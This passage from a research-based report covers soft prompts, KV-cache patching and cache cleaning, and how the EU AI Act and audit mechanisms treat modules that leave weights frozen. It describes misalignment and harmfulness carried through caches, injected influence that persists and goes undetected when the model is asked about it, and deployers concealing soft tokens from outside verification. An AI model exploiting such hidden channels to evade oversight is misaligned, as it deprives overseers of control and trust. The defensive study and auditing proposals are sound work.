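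Full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA at roughly eight times the learning rate. At the highest rate tested, the fully fine-tuned model answered in German almost every time, but the base model given its cache did so only 21 percent of the time. Misalignment also transferred poorly from fully fine-tuned models. Between 5 and 8 percent of their own answers were misaligned, but patching in their caches for the whole prompt raised the base model's rate to at most 1 percent.

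The cache carries a disposition most clearly when training was light. A developer can't assume that replacing the cache will remove an unwanted behaviour from a fine-tuned model, and doing so can also remove wanted behaviours. Loos and Eberle cite experiments by Lin, Liu and Wang, who had instruction-tuned models reuse the caches of their own base models. Most became more harmful, presumably because part of their safety training acted through the cache.

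It is also unclear how far the pattern extends beyond 12 narrow tasks and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. *KVShareArena* (2026), a benchmark in which some models read caches written by another version of themselves, found that the loss of quality differs even between two models with 8 billion parameters. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) reports that the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash could retrieve information from the cache of its later, post-trained version, but this doesn't show whether a base model also adopts the later model's dispositions.

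### Why trained soft prompts can carry skills that patching did not

Patching failed to give the base model most of the tested capabilities, yet the soft prompts that Zhang and colleagues distilled from experts trained with reinforcement learning recovered most of the experts' gains in mathematics and programming. A lack of power doesn't explain patching's failure, because a patched cache is the more powerful intervention. It replaces the keys and values of the user's own words, whereas a prefix in one attention layer can't change how attention divides among those words.

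Training probably explains much of it. When Loos and Eberle trained an adapter to extract records, the loss measured the answers of the fine-tuned model, which used its new weights both to read the prompt and to write the answer. The loss could therefore fall without the skill entering the cache, as long as the changed weights supplied it during writing. In Zhang's experiments the frozen base model wrote the answer, so the loss fell only if the soft tokens helped that model. Each update adjusted the tokens to the same weights they would later be used with.

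Suppose a task needs an output of 6, and the model multiplies a cached number by a weight of 3. Fine-tuning might leave the cached number at 1 and raise the weight to 6. Copying the 1 into the base model, where the weight is still 3, then gives 3, and the improvement is lost. Training only the cached number would raise it to 2, which gives 6 with the base model's own weight.

The tasks also differ, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Zhang's base models already had considerable mathematical ability, but the base models in the patching experiment had never seen the house format for records or the 194 labels for parsing sentences. A soft prompt might have failed on those tasks too. The most direct test would be to train one on the same examples as the adapters and use it with the same frozen base.

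Other evidence suggests such a prompt could work. A Cartridge can supply the contents of a document, and a description of a record format is a kind of document. Loos and Eberle also cite two studies in which the model that wrote the answer stayed frozen but matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Gupta and colleagues trained a prefix of keys and values, and Woo and colleagues trained a separate network to fill the cache. Loos and Eberle therefore treat their result as a description of what ordinary fine-tuning writes into the cache, not as a limit on what a cache can hold.

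### What remains after the injection is removed

Cache patching shows that the cache entries of ordinary tokens can carry a behaviour, so deleting a module's soft tokens during a conversation may not fully switch the module off. The entries that the model already computed for later words under the soft tokens' influence don't change, which is how a third of the improvement from Zhang's maths prompt could outlast the prompt.

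The same thing happens with written text. In *KV-Repurpose*, Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B prompts that began with "My name is" and a surname, followed by a document. They saved only the document's part of the cache, loaded it into a new conversation and asked for the name. For 35 of 100 surnames, the model answered correctly in at least one of three attempts, although the name was no longer in the text. It never gave the surname when the original prompt had contained no name. The prompt that created the cache had also asked the model to repeat the name, which may have made the name more likely to leave a trace in the saved cache, so 35 percent isn't an estimate for ordinary conversations.

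Conclusions can persist in the same way. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, the model had to decide whether to cancel an order based on the order's status. The entries for the status accounted for less than 1 percent of the decision. Replacing the eight most influential later entries, many of them for punctuation or line breaks, produced 74 to 79 percent of the change in the decision, while replacing eight random ones produced at most 3.5 percent. However, when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning first, it read the status again, and updating the status entries alone was enough to change the decision. Written reasoning might help less after a soft token has been removed, because the model would reread words whose entries were computed under the soft token's influence.

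Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, provide a particularly clean demonstration, with activation steering instead of soft tokens. They used a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters and steering vectors for nine concepts, such as cats, death and programming. The procedure had four steps:

1. Fix the text of a user message and the model's reply.
2. Add a concept's steering vector to the middle layers while the model computes the cache for this text.
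3. Remove the vector and add a second message asking whether the model detects an injected thought.
4. Measure the probability that the model's next word is "yes".

The text was the same with and without steering, so only the cache entries from the first exchange could make a difference. When the prompt only described the experiment, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without steering and 0.3 percent with it. The researchers then added a document explaining how earlier internal states can reach later tokens through the cache. This raised the probability to 0.8 percent without steering and 39.9 percent with it.

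The cache also held some information about which concept the vector represented. The researchers asked the model to choose the concept from a numbered list and read its preference from a layer close to the output. With the explanatory document, the choices carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of the 3.17 needed to identify all nine perfectly. The model recognised programming and truth almost every time, but it also chose them for many other concepts, and it almost never recognised cats or bread. Random vectors of the same size had very little effect on the yes-or-no question, so the effect there did not come from just any disturbance of that size.

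Whether this counts as introspection is disputed, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the model can report on an intervention. Either way, the vector's influence continued after the vector was removed, which is enough for the question of removal. Steering also affected answers to other questions. With some prompts, it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, but it barely changed the answers to easy factual questions.

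Asking the model is therefore a poor way to check that an injection is gone. In this experiment the model nearly always answered "no" unless it had the right prompt, even when its internal vectors near the output pointed strongly to "yes". The document that helped Qwen made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answer "yes" 97 percent of the time when there had been no steering. In a smaller exploratory test, Pearson-Vogel's group used a form of cache patching in which a misaligned fine-tuned model filled the cache for the first exchange and the base model then continued. The patch changed the base model's answers, but the model gave almost no sign of detecting it. The probability of "yes" rose by 11.9 points on questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but by only 0.8 points on questions about the intervention.

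### Cleaning the cache

Recomputing all the affected entries is the reliable way to remove an injection, but the computation required grows with the number of tokens after it. If a 100-token passage at the start of a 10,000-token conversation turns out to be harmful, removing it exactly requires recomputing the entries for the other 9,900 tokens.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, developed a cheaper approximation. A LoRA adapter for the frozen model reads the unwanted passage and the cache before it, then writes new keys and values in the passage's place. Training rewards the adapter when the model gives the answer it would have given without the passage:

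loss = −sum over t of ln p(a_t | repaired cache, question, a before t)

Here, a is the answer the model wrote from the clean text. The later cache entries still carry the passage's influence, and the new ones are trained to counteract it.

On tasks like those in its training, the method nearly matched full recomputation. As the context grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, its running time rose by 29.6 percent, while recomputation's rose 17.6-fold. It was also the best of the approximate methods on new documents containing false facts and on new tool-selection tasks with malicious instructions. But Li and colleagues trained it to remove passages of text, and whether it would work for soft tokens is unknown. Because it leaves the affected cache entries in place, an operator who needs the base model's exact behaviour still has to recompute them.

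Many servers also keep caches after a conversation ends, to avoid processing the same text twice. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, found that some shared stores identify a cache by its text and a few general details of the model, but not by the LoRA adapter in use. The server can then reuse a cache computed with one adapter for a request to another, which is accidental cache patching. In their tests, this lowered accuracy from 94 to 64 percent without producing an error message. A soft prompt could cause the same problem, because the text of a conversation is the same with and without it. Operators therefore need to protect stored caches against alteration and record which weights and modules produced them.

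## How the EU AI Act treats a module that leaves the weights unchanged

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is whoever develops the model and supplies it in the EU under their own name. The provider must document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A company that later adapts the model can also become a provider. The Act doesn't specify when this happens, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

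### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission gives an indicative criterion for this:

training compute of the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk, a class meant for the most advanced models, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

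The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so the provider documents its changes and its own training data, not the whole model. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the risks.

The points above concern outside modifiers. When the original provider keeps developing a model after pretraining, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the provider must keep its documentation up to date. A module that a provider attaches to its own model would probably come under these duties, however little compute training it took.

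The July 2025 text still appears to be current in December 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes the same 10^23 criterion as in 2025. It also lists amendments that the Digital Omnibus made to the Act in July 2026, none of which concerns modified models. Enforcement has begun. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

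### No rule for frozen weights

The guidelines contain no rule for modules that leave the weights unchanged. They mention plug-ins once, as something a developer may sell alongside an open-source model without losing the exemptions for such models. They describe fine-tuning as one way of modifying a model, so other methods could also count as modification.

How the rule applies to a module therefore depends on what counts as "the model". For models without systemic risk, the European Commission defines training compute as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". If the model is only the frozen base, training a module uses no such compute, so no module could reach the threshold. If the model includes the module, the module's training counts. The second reading has some support, since the Commission says it understands "model" broadly, and for systemic-risk models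 it counts all compute that contributes to capabilities. This reading fits a coprocessor with billions of weights, which looks like part of a new model, better than it fits a Cartridge, which works more like a document in the prompt.

### The coprocessor and the one-third threshold

Suppose a company other than Google had trained the coprocessor and sold it with Gemma-2 2B. The guidelines estimate the training compute of a large language model as

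compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training Gemma-2 2B took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP (6 × 2.6 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens). The Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose language model is more than 10^23 FLOP, so Gemma-2 2B probably falls outside these rules, even with the coprocessor's training included. It might still be covered, because the guidelines allow exceptions for unusually capable models below the threshold, and a recital in the Act attributes significant generality to models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The calculation below therefore illustrates how the rule would work for a larger base model with the same proportions.

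The coprocessor was trained on 210 billion tokens of text, about a tenth of the 2 trillion used to pretrain Gemma. But with 32 latents, the base model processed about 840 billion positions during that training by Coda-Forno and colleagues' compute formula, which is 42 percent of Gemma's pretraining token count.

Positions are only a rough proxy for compute. The 6 in the Commission's formula stands for about two operations per parameter to run the model forward, two to carry the error back through the layers, and two to work out the changes to the weights. A frozen base skips the last two, and for the original text it skips the backward steps entirely. The coprocessor needs all six, but the count of positions leaves its work out. For one text of 2,048 tokens with 32 latents at each of 128 insertion points, the operations per parameter are roughly:

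- original text in the base: 2,048 × 2 = 4,096
- latents and copied tokens in the base: 6,144 × 4 = 24,576
- soft tokens in the coprocessor: 4,096 × 6 = 24,576

The total is 53,248, as much as ordinary training on 8,875 tokens. Over the whole run, this comes to about 45 percent of Gemma's pretraining compute. The table shows this percentage for each way of counting, excluding the extra compute that attention needs over long texts.

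| What is counted | 16 latents | 32 latents | 64 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to Gemma's own weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens of training text | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Operations in the coprocessor only | 10 | 21 | 42 |
| Positions processed by Gemma | 31 | 42 | 63 |
| Operations in both networks | 28 | 45 | 80 |

Whether the coprocessor with 32 latents exceeds the one-third threshold depends on a definition that is unclear in the guidelines. If everything counts, the estimate is 45 percent, but the Commission accepts an error of 30 percent in these estimates, so the true figure could be as low as 31.5 percent, just under a third.

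### A Cartridge and a soft prompt

The other two modules are nowhere near the threshold. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a good Cartridge in about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors. The European Commission also gives a formula based on hardware, which multiplies the number of processors, the seconds of use, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. With the speed and the 50 percent utilisation that the Commission assumes for H100s, the Cartridge took

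8 × 1,800 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 7 × 10^18 FLOP

A base model that only just met the general-purpose criterion would have a threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 4,700 times as much.

Zhang and colleagues trained each 256-vector prompt in their experiments on combining soft prompts on 200 batches of 64 answers, using a 4-billion-parameter model. Even if every answer had been 20,000 tokens long, the Commission's first formula would give about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly the same as for the Cartridge.

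When a soft prompt is trained to imitate an expert model, most of the computation goes into training the expert, which the guidelines do not count. The count is broadest for models with systemic risk. Even then, a developer must include the computation used to generate private training data, including discarded answers, but not the computation used to train a parent model for distillation. A soft prompt can therefore pass on the results of a long reinforcement-learning run while counting as a tiny modification.

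Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines also don't say whether small modifications are counted together, and advises companies to keep a running total. If modifications are counted together, a company that trained a Cartridge for each of 5,000 documents could cross the lowest possible threshold, although the model might load only three Cartridges for any one answer.

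### Compute as a measure of change

The threshold rests on a reasonable expectation that large amounts of compute produce significant changes, but small amounts can produce them too. The coprocessor with 32 latents raised Gemma's GSM8K score by 5.4 points, while a soft prompt, which took less compute to train, raised Qwen3-32B's score on real software problems by 20.75 points. The models and tests differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but the soft prompt's effect was clearly not negligible.

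This matters most for models with systemic risk. The Commission gives duties to a modifier above the threshold partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. But the provider of an open-weight model also can't foresee every small file that someone might train for it.

The main reply is that the threshold is only indicative. The test is whether the change is significant, so in principle a soft prompt trained with little compute could make the soft prompt's developer a provider if it gave the model a dangerous new capability. The European Commission also describes the threshold as forward-looking and says it may be revised. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* is much less flexible. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.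 A small developer who reads that will probably not go on to check whether their change is significant.

Compute has a practical advantage because a developer can estimate it before training, whereas capabilities have to be tested afterwards. A rule for modules could use compute as a first filter. If a module is meant to extend what the model can do in a dangerous area, the rule could also require testing the model with and without it.

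### Duties that attach to the finished system

The Act also regulates AI systems, the products that people build from models. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company offering a chatbot under its own brand is the provider of that system, even if it has fine-tuned the model only modestly. A system provider's duties don't depend on training compute, so they are the same whether the company changed the weights or loaded a soft prompt.

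The Act's requirements depend on how a system is used. A system that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk. Its provider must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and have the system's conformity assessed before putting it on the market. According to Mayer Brown, the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Under draft guidance from May 2026, a system will also count as high-risk if its provider advertises it for general use without excluding high-risk uses.

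The Act places few or no requirements on most other systems. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to an AI, and the Act forbids harmful manipulation by any system, which could cover soft tokens that secretly steer users. But the European Commission cites an estimate, from when it was preparing the Act, that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements. A programming assistant with a powerful soft prompt could easily be among the lightly regulated systems.

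A substantial modification to a high-risk system can require a new conformity assessment, but it is unclear whether replacing a module counts as one. If a recruiter's software supplier replaces the soft prompt used to rank applicants, different people may get interviews even though the base model is the same. The answer should depend on how the replacement affects the ranking. In June 2026 the AI Office was still working on guidelines about substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

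### What an outside party can check

Enforcing rules about modules also requires a way to find out which ones are running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms for governing models in use through monitoring, verification and enforcement. Existing compute thresholds, including the EU's, attach no duties to this stage. Soft tokens fall between training and use, since developers train them, but with little compute, and they take effect only when the model runs.

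Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 mechanisms have a technical basis already in commercial use, but the rating assumes a cooperative deployer (the company running the model) and users of low to medium capability. No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state deployer. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

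One threat in Ansari's analysis is a deployer that lies about which model it is running. A deployer that uses a module doesn't have to lie, because it can truthfully name the base model and prove that the weights are the published ones without mentioning the soft tokens in the cache. An outsider who can only send text and read answers may notice that behaviour has changed, but can't tell whether a module, fine-tuning or a hidden written prompt caused the change. If the base weights are public, the outsider can also run the bare model, and a consistent difference between its answers and the deployer's would show that the deployer had added something, though not what it was.

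Cloud companies could help because they host the computation. Ansari cites proposals for them to act as record-keepers and verifiers, but warns that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy. A model running on someone's own computer has no such intermediary.

### A record of what was running

A useful record would let someone else reassemble the model that gave an answer. It would contain at least:

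- **Base version:** the exact weights, identified by a checksum, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does.
- **Module version:** a checksum and training history for each module and, for a memory that changes during use, a saved copy of its contents.
- **Injection point:** whether the vectors enter at the input or in the cache, at which positions and layers, in what order, and what decides when they load.
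- **Combination tested:** which modules testers loaded together, and the results with and without them.

Each request's log would then need only a reference to this record and the modules active at the time, which reveals much less about users than storing their conversations. The record should include the order of the modules because the same steering tokens can succeed in one order and fail in another.

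To check whether a record is true, an auditor with access to the files can recompute the checksums, rerun a sample of requests that users have agreed to share, and compare the model's probabilities with those logged at the time. Small differences from rounding are normal, but a missing or substituted module should usually produce larger ones. This would catch a deployer that logged one module and ran another, as long as the auditor chose the sample.

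Getting the record to the original provider is harder. Orrick notes that the Act doesn't require downstream modifiers to tell the provider what they changed, although the provider seems to remain responsible for modifications below the threshold. Orrick recommends contracts with reporting duties and audit rights. Such contracts can work for a commercial model, but a provider that adds these terms to an open-source licence may lose the Act's open-source exemptions, which depend on people being free to use and modify the model.
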